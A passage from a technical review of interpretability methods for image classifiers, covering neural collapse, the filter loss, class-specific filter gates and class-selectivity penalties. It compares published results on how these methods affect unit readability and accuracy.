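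Ordinary training still aligns many units with human concepts, though the experiment does not show why. A penalty on single units could strengthen or disturb this alignment, depending on the penalty's formula, and either change would barely affect test accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues also found rotated mixtures of units that seemed to match a concept when judged by the images that activated them most. One appeared to respond consistently to heads, but its overlap score over the whole data set was lower than the best single unit's. The few images that activate a unit most are therefore weak evidence that a penalty has made it interpretable.

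### Dropout, batch normalisation and width

Bau and colleagues also varied how they trained the scene network. The baseline, which included dropout, had a top-1 accuracy of 50.0%. Without dropout, accuracy was 49.2%, and the fifth layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a mini-batch, accuracy rose to 50.5% but the number of detectors fell substantially. This fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because networks trained from different random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors.

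They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes of a layer, but they did not test this. The result is a reason for caution about SHADE and similar penalties, which also work one unit at a time with batch statistics, because acting on single units does not guarantee readable units. A fair comparison would also need the same dropout and batch normalisation with and without the penalty, since both can change the number of detectors.

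Bau and colleagues tripled the fifth layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers above it with averaging. The layer then detected many more distinct concepts, and accuracy fell by only half a point. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more concepts. A unit-wise penalty works against this gain from width, because its pressure to switch units off grows as the layer widens.

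The training task also affects which concepts the units match. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, and networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent what the task requires. A lamp detector, for instance, helps to distinguish a bedroom from a street. But some bedrooms have no lamp, so the unit's activation varies within the class, and a within-class penalty would discourage the unit even though it is useful.

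### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho described what happens when training continues after a network classifies almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image data sets, without any within-class penalty, and followed the last hidden layer. They found four changes, which they named neural collapse:

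- NC1: the representations of a class shrink towards their mean.
- NC2: the class means become equally long and equally far apart, like the corners of a regular simplex.
- NC3: the classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

For the first change they use the measure

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / (number of classes)

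Σ_W describes the spread within classes, Σ_B the spread between class means, and † marks a generalised inverse. The measure is a ratio of within-class to between-class variation, so unlike raw variance, it does not fall when a network merely shrinks its activations.

Papyan and colleagues list "better interpretability" among the benefits of collapse. Collapse simplifies the layer's geometry and the rule that turns it into a decision, but they did not compare units with concepts or test the units on people. NC1 holds under any rotation, and the simplex can point in any direction, so a fully collapsed layer can have readable or unreadable units. Each unit in such a layer has one fixed value per class, so, like a minimal sufficient statistic, the layer keeps nothing about an image beyond its class.

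Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connected collapse to the quantity that the penalties target. They add a little noise to the layer and prove that

I(X;Z|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

V is the average squared distance of a representation from its class mean, after rescaling so that the longest representation has length 1. σ is the size of the noise on the same scale. With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the layer holds at most 0.5 nats (0.7 bits) of information beyond the class. If V falls to 0.0001, the limit falls to 0.007 bits. The right-hand side of the bound equals the class-conditional KL penalty when each class reference is centred on the class mean and has the same noise. Ordinary training, with no extra loss term, therefore lowers a bound that some designers penalise directly.

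### What is left for a penalty to do

A penalty can make collapse in the last layer happen sooner. Sakamoto and Sato show that collapse can come long after the network has fitted its training images, depending on the strength of weight decay. Stronger weight decay may already have some of the penalty's effect, which could help explain why REVE gained little over well-tuned baselines.

A penalty might also make collapse carry over to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 collapsed on the training images of CIFAR-10 but not on the test images, though other researchers have found that collapse does extend to test images and even to new classes. Likewise, a low penalty on the training images does not guarantee that the layer will be compact on the images a person inspects.

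Earlier layers keep more variation within each class. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 ReLU units each. Once training had begun, NC1 was lower in each successive layer, and it fell in every layer as training continued. The table shows averages over ten runs for the last hidden layer, before and after training. A unit is "silent" for a class if it outputs zero for every training image of that class.

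| Data set | NC1 | Units silent for an average class | Units silent for some classes only, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 → 0.004 | 19% → 26% | 60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 → 0.002 | 21% → 29% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 → 0.034 | 14% → 24% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 → 0.0013 | 20% → 56% | over 99% |

A unit that is silent for a class has zero entropy within that class. Ordinary training thus produced much of the low within-class entropy that a unit-wise penalty encourages, and left many units active for only some classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used only ReLU units, a squared-error loss and one weight-decay setting, so the share of silent units may differ under other conditions.

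*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the ratio of depth to width controls how NC1 decreases across layers in linear networks, which are simple enough to solve because they have no activation functions. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for ResNets and transformers under weight regularisation are nearly collapsed, and more so with more blocks. In the paper's experiments with 2 to 34 blocks, the last layer also came closer to collapse as depth increased.

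Their proof covers any fixed number of final layers, such as the last five, but not a fixed share of the layers, such as the last tenth. It also assumes that each input has one correct label. Súkeník and colleagues do not expect collapse when a language model learns to predict the next word, because the same text can continue in many ways. Even where labels are unambiguous, collapse can be slow. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer trained on MNIST digits first reached an NC1 below 0.05 after 400 to 420 passes through the data and levelled off at about 0.02.

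A penalty can therefore change early and middle layers the most. These layers also contained most of AlexNet's colour and texture units.

### Fine-grained meaning after collapse

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested how much detail neural collapse removes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. The last layer collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster still contained two smaller groups that matched the original classes.

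Yang and colleagues split each cluster in two with an unsupervised method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

The detail that survives depends on how different the subclasses look. With CIFAR-100's natural groupings, bicycles became hard to tell apart from motorcycles, and crabs from lobsters, while buses and trains stayed distinct from bicycles. The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture.

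A collapsed layer can still separate dogs from airplanes, but only through tiny differences that a person looking at one unit would probably miss. A within-class penalty acts on those differences and, if strong enough, could erase them, although Yang and colleagues did not try one.

Collapse also occurs with arbitrary labels. When Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR-10 class into two, the representations first formed ten clusters matching the original classes, then moved towards twenty. Lower within-class variation can therefore reflect arbitrary labels as well as visible differences between images.

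A comparison of layers suggests that the lost detail has practical value. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, one strongly collapsed (NC1 of 0.39) and one less collapsed (NC1 of 2.18). The strongly collapsed layer had a lower error on the original classes, 12.6% against 15.5%, but a higher average error when classifiers for eight other data sets used the same layers, 66.4% against 41.9%. Other differences between the layers may explain part of this gap, but the result fits the theory that a layer that keeps little information beyond the training labels is a poor source for answering other questions about an image.

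### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Concept matching depends on a fixed vocabulary of concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) avoided this by testing whether people could predict a unit's activation. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

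With natural images as examples, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Neither size nor extra data made units easier to predict, and participants did slightly worse on the newest architectures than on GoogLeNet. The 2026 study *Capability ≠ Interpretability* supports this finding.

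The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activity. Accuracy dropped steeply, and it fell close to chance when the examples were synthetic images optimised to excite the unit. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes often became hard to predict with less extreme images.

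SHADE assumes that a unit detects a pattern that is either present or absent. In the harder test, the distribution of each unit's activity had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no second peak for "present". If SHADE does push units towards two separate values, they should have fewer in-between responses, and people might do better on the harder images. Running the same test on matched networks with and without SHADE would show whether they do.

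Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for properties of a unit's activity that predict its interpretability. Units that were active on few images were no easier to predict than others, so a penalty that makes units less active need not make them more interpretable. They found no reliable link between interpretability and how concentrated the activity is within an image either. In the 2026 study, by contrast, this concentration was the strongest predictor of interpretability.

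### What observation cannot show

A unit that matches a concept shows where the concept appears in an image, but not whether the network uses the concept. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) separates the two questions by giving each concept one direction for reading it from a layer and another for writing it into the layer.

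Suppose one unit outputs redness plus brightness, and a second outputs brightness alone. Later layers can recover redness by subtracting the second unit from the first, so the reading direction for redness is (1, −1). Making an image's representation redder changes only the first unit, so the writing direction is (1, 0). Someone who inspects the second unit would label it a brightness detector and might think that the network's decision depends on brightness, but the unit's only role may be to correct the first. If a within-class penalty switched off the second unit because brightness varies within classes, later layers could no longer recover redness cleanly.

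To find out whether a concept matters, one has to change it and measure the effect. Doumanoglou and colleagues shift a representation along the writing direction, record the change in each class's probability, and compare it with the change caused by shifts in random directions.

Scoring single units can also miss concepts that are present. Network Dissection can label any direction in a layer, and Doumanoglou and colleagues use it on directions that mix many units. Therefore, when a layer has fewer single-unit detectors after a penalty, scoring only the units cannot show whether the layer has lost some concepts or spread them over several units.

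## Experiments against labelled object parts

Network Dissection scores units after training. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead added a penalty during training, the filter loss, so that each filter in a late layer would respond to one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. They trained with only class labels, then checked the filters against parts that people had outlined. Like SHADE, the filter loss comes from information theory, but it lowers a different entropy.

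### The filter loss, step by step

For each image, a convolutional filter produces a map Z_i of n × n numbers, one per position. Zhang, Wu and Zhu described the maps they wanted with n² + 1 templates of the same size. Each of the n² positive templates represents the part at one position. Its entry at a distance of d steps from that position, counted horizontally and vertically, is

τ × max(1 − 4d/n, −1), with τ = 0.5/n²

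In a 14 × 14 map, the entries fall from τ at the centre to below zero four steps away and to −τ seven steps away. The negative template, used for images without the part, is −τ everywhere.

To compare a map with a template, one multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. A map whose only response is 10 at one position scores 10τ against the template centred there. If the map has a second response of 10, seven or more steps away, no template gives it a score above zero, because the two responses cancel. The probability of a map given a template T is then

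p(map | T) = exp(score) / (sum of exp(score) over all the training maps)

and every template has the same prior probability, 1/(n² + 1). The filter loss is the negative mutual information

−I(Z_i;T)

It is lowest when each map leaves no doubt about which template fits.

Unlike SHADE's penalty, the filter loss depends on the labels during training. Each filter belongs to the class whose images activate it most. For images of that class, the training step uses the positive template centred on the strongest response in the filter's map, and for all other images it uses the negative template.

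Zhang, Wu and Zhu also added a mask, which is separate from the loss. It multiplies each map by the positive template centred on its strongest response and sets any negative result to zero. In a 14 × 14 map, at most 25 of the 196 positions can then be nonzero. The network also applies the mask to every image during testing, since the class is not known in advance.

### Class uncertainty instead of within-class entropy

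The loss splits into three terms:

−I(Z_i;T) = −H(T) + H(present or absent | Z_i) + p(present) × H(position | Z_i, present)

The entropy of the templates, H(T), is a constant. The next term is the uncertainty about whether the image shows the filter's part, which Zhang, Wu and Zhu treat as uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's class. This is a yes-or-no version of the class uncertainty H(Y|Z_i). The last term, the spatial entropy, is the remaining uncertainty about where in the image the part is.

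SHADE aims at H(Z_i|Y) instead. To see the difference, suppose that the headlight is in a different quarter of the picture in each of the four car images, and that a filter's map has one position per quarter. All values are in bits:

| Filter | Class uncertainty | Within-class entropy | Doubt about position in a car image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on every image | 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| On at the headlight, silent for boats | 0 | 1 | 0 |
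| On in all four quarters for cars, silent for boats | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The silent filter minimises a within-class penalty but cannot help identify the class. The headlight filter identifies the class perfectly, but its map varies among cars because the headlight appears in different positions. If the within-class penalty applies to the whole map, the best filter that still identifies the class is one that is active everywhere for cars. The filter loss instead favours the headlight filter, so it rewards variation within a class as long as that variation is the position of a single part. In a 14 × 14 map, that position can carry up to log₂ 196 ≈ 7.6 bits.

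The filter loss also penalises some units that a within-class penalty does not, such as Blot and colleagues' wheel detector, which responds to both cars and trucks. The filter loss would assign it to one of the two classes and suppress its response to the other. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar filter, with a selectivity score of 0.92 for dogs and 0.31 for cats. Amplifying all filters associated with cats, including this one, to change the network's prediction from dog to cat sometimes made the network more confident that the image showed a dog.

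The class term is weaker in the formula than this description suggests. If "absent" and each position in a 14 × 14 map have equal priors, "absent" has a probability of only 1/197. The uncertainty about present or absent is then at most about 0.05 bits, against up to 7.6 bits for position. In practice the class probably matters more than that, because the label selects the template at every training step.

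Zhang, Wu and Zhu linked their method to the information bottleneck, reasoning that a filter for one part discards information about the rest of the image. They first wrote that this "maximizes" the mutual information between the image and the maps. The extended paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), replaces that word with "minimizes". Neither paper measures the mutual information.

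### Results on animal parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu used AlexNet and three versions of VGG, all pretrained on ImageNet. They applied the filter loss and the mask to the last convolutional layer and to a new layer they added above it. They then trained each network further, usually to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images. The test images came from three collections with labelled animal parts, including VOC Part, which outlines the parts of six animals.

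Their part-interpretability score adapts the overlap score of Network Dissection. A filter matches a part in an image if the overlap exceeds 0.2, five times the cut-off that Bau and colleagues used. The filter's score is the share of images showing the part in which it matches, for whichever part suits it best. On VOC Part, the averages over all filters and animals were:

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, filter loss and mask | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, filter loss and mask (%) |
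|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.40 | 93.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.66 | 95.39 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.82 | 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.74 | 95.47 |

The average AlexNet filter matched its best part in about 65% of the relevant images, up from 35%. Of the 24 combinations of network and animal, only VGG-S on sheep got worse. But the change also lowered accuracy in every network, and VGG-16 made more than three times as many errors.

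When the networks had to tell all six animals apart, both part interpretability and accuracy improved. With the usual cross-entropy loss, part interpretability in VGG-16 rose from 0.723 to 0.897 and accuracy from 89.71% to 91.60%. Accuracy rose by 6 points in VGG-M and 8 in VGG-S. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that giving filters a clear meaning early makes later training easier. But the modified networks also have an extra layer and a mask, so the accuracy gain may not come from the filter loss.

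A second measure, location instability, does not depend on outlines. It measures how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head varies between images, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. If a filter always responds to the shoulder, its strongest response should stay at a similar distance from the head. On VOC Part, location instability fell from 0.140 to 0.088 for AlexNet and from 0.139 to 0.096 for VGG-16. The measure gives credit to a filter that detects an unnamed part, such as half a head, but it would fail for an animal like a snake, whose parts move relative to one another.

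### How much the mask contributes

The 2019 paper includes a control that changes the interpretation of these results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained networks with the mask but without the filter loss, and others with an ordinary extra layer and neither. They obtained these values of location instability on VOC Part, where lower is better:

| Network | Ordinary | Extra ordinary layer | Mask only | Mask and filter loss |
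|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

In the top layer, the mask accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The information-theoretic penalty adds at most 0.002 and makes the result slightly worse for VGG-16. The mask also explains part of the drop in accuracy, since the masked networks without the penalty were also less accurate than the ordinary ones.

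The filter loss has a clearer effect one layer lower. In the first of the two modified layers of VGG-16, location instability averaged over 30 animals was 0.142 for the ordinary network, 0.136 with the mask only, and 0.118 with both the mask and the loss. The loss also concentrates activity before the mask is applied. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the share of a filter's activity that fell inside the region the mask would keep. The loss raised this share from 37% to 57% in VGG-16, from 25% to 47% in VGG-M, and from 22% to 41% in VGG-S. This is good evidence that the loss works as designed, but weaker evidence of readability, because the mask has the same shape as the templates in the loss.

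No such control exists for part interpretability, the measure with the largest gains. Zhang, Wu and Zhu computed it on feature maps after applying the mask, which confines each filter's responses to one compact region, while the ordinary networks had no mask. A compact region overlaps a head more easily than scattered responses do, so an unknown share of the rise from 0.348 to 0.654 comes from the mask rather than a change in what the filter detects.

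A separate experiment tested the class half of the loss in networks that distinguish the six animals. In VGG-16 with the filter loss, a filter's average peak response was 948.9 on its own class and 81.5 on the others, a ratio of about 12. With the mask only, the responses were 40.5 and 12.9, a ratio of about 3. The filter loss raised the ratio in all six combinations of network and classification loss, though in VGG-S only from 2.3 to 3.1 in one case and from 5.0 to 6.1 in the other.

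The jump in absolute size is a side effect of the formula. Because τ is so small, a response of 10 barely distinguishes one template from another, but a response of 1,000 does so clearly. A network can therefore lower the filter loss by making its activations larger, just as it can lower a variance penalty by making them smaller.

### Limits of the method and later reruns

People can name the resulting filters, but the filters do not cover the animal evenly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues hand-labelled the filters of their cat network and found that 56% responded to eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. Someone inspecting this layer would find many near-duplicates and little about the legs or fur. A smaller change to the image was also enough to make the networks misclassify it.

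The loss assumes that each image contains a single object and that no two classes share a part. It does not suit early layers, whose filters detect textures. When there are many classes, each gets few filters, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues expected to lower accuracy.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu left out residual networks on the grounds that their shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in a single map. Shen, Wei and colleagues, who included the first designer of the filter loss, later tried them in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). Accuracy on VOC Part fell from 97.77% to 93.30% in ResNet-18 and from 98.29% to 96.55% in DenseNet-121, another network with shortcuts.

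Shen and colleagues also objected that the templates allow only ball-shaped parts, which excludes the sky or the outline of a wing. They replaced the templates with a loss on groups of filters:

−Σ over groups (similarity of the group's filters to one another) / (their similarity to all filters)

The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their maps over the training images, plus 1. Filters in one group therefore learn to respond to the same region, whatever its shape. This is the opposite of decorrelation, and it would raise a unit-wise entropy penalty.

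Shen and colleagues measured how evenly a filter's active region spread over labelled parts, and how much of the image the filters covered together. At equal coverage, the grouped filters were more consistent than those trained with the filter loss. Ordinary filters were barely more consistent than randomly shuffled maps. Bau and colleagues rated ordinary filters more favourably in Network Dissection, probably because they scored only the strongest 0.5% of responses. Networks with grouped filters were also more accurate than those trained with the filter loss in most comparisons, with ResNet-18 reaching 96.90% on VOC Part.

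### Class-specific filters

Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, dropped the demand for a part and kept the demand for a class. They gave the last convolutional layer a gate, a table G with one row per class and one column per filter, whose entries lie between 0 and 1 and are learned. During part of the training, the network multiplies each filter's map by the entry in the row of the image's correct class. The objective is

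classification error + λ₁ × classification error with the gate + λ₂ × penalty on a large total of G

At least one entry in each column must be 1, so every filter serves at least one class, and the last term keeps most other entries near zero. If the gate closes a headlight filter for boats, the network must classify boats without it. Similar classes may share a filter. The network does not use the gate during testing.

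Liang and colleagues scored each filter by the highest mutual information between its average activity and any one class, then averaged the scores over filters. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.112 without the gate and 0.160 with it, while accuracy rose from 91.69% to 91.92%. The maximum score with ten equally common classes is 0.325 nats, so the average rose from about a third of the maximum to about half. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.76% to 67.84% with the gate.

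They tested whether the network depends on the filters by removing those that the gate had assigned to planes. The network could then no longer recognise planes, while an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. They also used the active region of a single filter to locate the animal in a photograph. For cats, the average overlap with the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47. This shows that the filters respond more to the object and less to its surroundings, but not which feature of a cat a filter detects.

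In *PICNN*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2023) got much less favourable results when they applied the gate to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 83.0%, and the mutual-information score fell from 0.191 to 0.132 instead of rising. The score also fell on two other data sets, where accuracy hardly changed. Guo and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet and used 128 filters, whereas Liang and colleagues had trained a smaller network from scratch with 64. The two results therefore do not strictly contradict each other, but they do show that the benefit depends on the setup.

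Guo and colleagues tested the grouped filters of Shen and colleagues in the same comparison. The grouped filters scored 0.067, about a third of the ordinary network's 0.191. Filters trained to match a part or region were thus less useful than ordinary filters for identifying the class.

Their own method also ties filters to classes, but it samples each filter's class membership from learned probabilities. At first they used the correct label to select the filters, and the loss for that step quickly dropped to zero because the selection gave away the label. They fixed this by sampling a label from the network's prediction instead. The gate of Liang and colleagues also uses the correct label, so it may allow the same shortcut.

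The new method reached a score of 0.243 on CIFAR-10 with 95.1% accuracy. With only the filters for one class, the network was still 94.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network's filters were grouped at random, so the comparison favours the new method. With more classes, the new method reduced accuracy, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues had expected. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200.

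### Separating mixed filters after training

Leaving the classifier unchanged avoids part of the accuracy problem. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) moves the filter loss to a second network, which translates a trained classifier's feature maps into part filters and uses them to reconstruct the classifier's later layers. The part filters were not enough for a good reconstruction, so the second network also has an ordinary track for textures, and a loss term keeps that track's share small. The need for this track suggests that the classifier relies on information the part filters do not carry.

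Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* that such after-the-fact explanations often do a poor job of capturing how the original network arrives at its predictions. Researchers have therefore recently tried to rewrite the trained network itself. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) identifies filters that respond to unrelated concepts and splits each into several filters, one per concept. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related approach that inserts layers of single-concept filters and tunes them until the network performs about as well as the original.

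*DUNE* (2026) splits a unit into several without changing the network's function. It collects the inputs that activate the unit most, groups them by which units in the layer below caused the response, and gives the new units weights that add up to the original weights. Suppose a unit computes 2 × wheel + 3 × porthole from two units in the layer below. It responds to both cars and boats, so it leaves the class uncertain. *DUNE* replaces it with one unit that computes 2 × wheel and another that computes 3 × porthole. A person can name each new unit, and their sum equals the old value for every image. Unlike a within-class penalty, the split discards no information.

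## Experiments that raise or lower class selectivity

The filter loss and the class gates both tie filters to classes, but each came with other changes, such as a mask or a second classification error, so it is hard to say what caused their effects on accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos varied only class selectivity, by adding a term to the loss that raises or lowers the selectivity of the hidden units. They trained the same networks with many weights on that term.

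### What the selectivity index measures

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted the index from neuroscience, where researchers use similar ones to describe how brain cells respond. For a convolutional filter, one averages the activity over all positions in the map and then over all images of each class. These class averages go into the index defined earlier, (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

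Unlike a within-class penalty, the index ignores how much a unit varies among images of the same class. To see the difference, take three on/off units in a network that sorts the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, six of which are animals:

| Unit | On for | Class selectivity | Within-class entropy (bits) | Information about the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant unit | every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
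| Frog detector | every frog | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Leg detector | every image of the six animals | 0.29 | 0 | 0.97 |

A within-class penalty gives all three units the best possible score. The class selectivity index ranks the frog detector far above the leg detector, because the leg detector is also on for five of the nine classes outside its top class, so its mean activation over those nine, μ_rest, is 0.56. Yet the leg detector gives twice as much information about the class, and a person could say what either unit detects.

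A highly selective unit's response can also vary within its preferred class. If the frog detector fired for only half of the frogs, its selectivity would still be 1, but its within-class entropy would rise to 0.1 bits. Leavitt and Morcos give a more extreme example, a unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else. Its selectivity is also 1, although it doesn't respond to nearly all cats. They therefore also measured "precision", the fraction of a unit's most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among those images. With the top 1,000 images, the ten-cat unit's precision is only 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.1.

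The index also depends on the number of classes. An on/off unit that is always on for k of C classes scores (C − k)/(C + k − 2). The wheel detector for cars and trucks, which scored 0.33 with three classes, therefore scores 0.8 with ten and 0.99 with 200. A unit that is on for half of 200 classes scores 0.34 but gives 1 bit of information about the class, compared with 0.05 bits for a single-class detector. Eight such units can identify all 200 classes, because they have 2⁸ = 256 on/off patterns. A layer can therefore determine the class perfectly, with zero within-class entropy, even if all its units have low selectivity.

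### Changing selectivity during training

The loss in the experiments was

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

Training lowers selectivity when α is negative and raises it when α is positive. Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective. Because the selectivity index is a ratio, a network cannot change it by shrinking all its activations, whereas it can reduce a variance penalty that way. However, each mini-batch must contain several images per class. Leavitt and Morcos trained one network with 4,096 images per batch, or about 20 per class, whereas SHADE was run with batches of 16.

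They used two data sets: CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. For each value of α they trained 20 copies of each network from different random starting weights, except for the larger ResNet50, with five copies. The table shows what happened when they lowered selectivity:

| Network and data set | Mean selectivity without the term | Mean selectivity with the term | Change in accuracy (points) |
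|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 |

ResNet18's accuracy rose the most at α = −1, from 51.57% to 53.60%. ResNet50 gained more than 1 point on Tiny ImageNet. ResNet20 lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell 20-fold. Below a selectivity of about 0.10, ResNet18's accuracy dropped increasingly fast, so the network seems to need some class-tuned units, or at least to have trouble training without them.

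Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, even at the smallest weight, α = 0.1. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5, which is a twentieth of the largest weight tested. At a weight of 2, the networks with raised selectivity were 6 percentage points less accurate than those with lowered selectivity.

Leavitt and Morcos checked several other explanations for this loss:

- **Dead units.** In ResNet20, though not in ResNet18, raising selectivity left many units silent for every image. Replacing the ReLU with a function that also lets small negative values through revived all of them, but accuracy barely recovered.
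- **Rare activity.** A unit can score high by responding to very few images. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, however, most units still responded to over 80% of images, and accuracy had already fallen by 5 points.
- **Fixed preferences.** The term might lock each unit into the class it happened to favour at the start. Nearly all units changed their favourite class at least once, and introducing the term gradually over the first five passes through the data reduced the loss only slightly.

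Having too few units may explain part of the drop in accuracy. In a standard ResNet18, the early layers have 64 units each. If each unit responded to only one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet would have no unit, and later layers could not tell them apart. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell even faster in ResNet20, which had only ten classes to separate.

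The effect also depended on the layer. Lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and hardly affected ResNet20's. Lowering it in the last three improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, over a narrow range of penalty weights, and reduced ResNet20's. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy at both ends of the network, even in the layers just before the decision. Similarly, networks sometimes lost accuracy when researchers tied late filters to single classes.

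### A closer relative of the within-class penalties

Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a different measure, the discriminability index d′:

d′ = (μ_max − μ_rest) / √(½ (σ²_max + σ²_rest))

σ²_max is the variance of the unit's activity within its favourite class, and σ²_rest is its variance over all the other images. Because these variances are in the denominator, d′ rises when a unit's activity varies less within its class, so d′ is the closest of these measures to a within-class penalty. Accuracy fell quickly as d′ was raised. Lowering d′ had modest effects and did not produce the gain that ResNet18 had shown with the selectivity index.

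This is consistent with the accuracy gain from Choi and Rhee's within-class variance penalty, because σ²_rest also includes the differences between the other classes. The leg detector is on for five of the other classes and off for four, which limits its d′ to about 1.3. The frog detector has no variance in either group, and only a small constant in the denominator keeps its d′ finite. A within-class penalty does not affect the leg detector, while a reward for d′ pushes it to become a detector for a single class. The experiments therefore show that forcing units to specialise in one class lowers accuracy, but not that reducing variation within classes does.

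### Did the selectivity only move?

A network could satisfy the selectivity penalty by moving class selectivity from single units to weighted mixtures of units. Rotating AlexNet's fifth layer had similarly removed concepts from individual units without changing what the layer could compute.

Leavitt and Morcos first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best-matching combinations of units in two networks and gives a distance that ignores rotations. If the term had only rotated the layers, networks trained with it would be as close to ordinary networks as they are to one another. They were further from ordinary networks for every weight on the term in ResNet20 and for all but the smallest in ResNet18. The layers therefore held different information or arranged it in a way that no rotation can undo, but this comparison does not show that the difference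 concerned class selectivity.

The more direct check was to search for the rotation of each layer that gives the highest average selectivity. The search allowed only rotations and reflections, since otherwise it could point every new axis in the single most selective direction. The resulting selectivity was always higher than that of the actual units, as expected, but it fell as the weight on the term grew. The term therefore reduced selectivity in the layer as a whole, not just in individual units. The search follows gradients and may miss the best rotation, so the true maximum may be somewhat higher.

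In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity hardly changed with the weight, even though individual units became less selective. Class information close to the output therefore seems to have moved into mixtures of units. Inspecting those layers one unit at a time would reveal fewer class detectors, although the detectors still exist as directions in the layer.

### Removing single units

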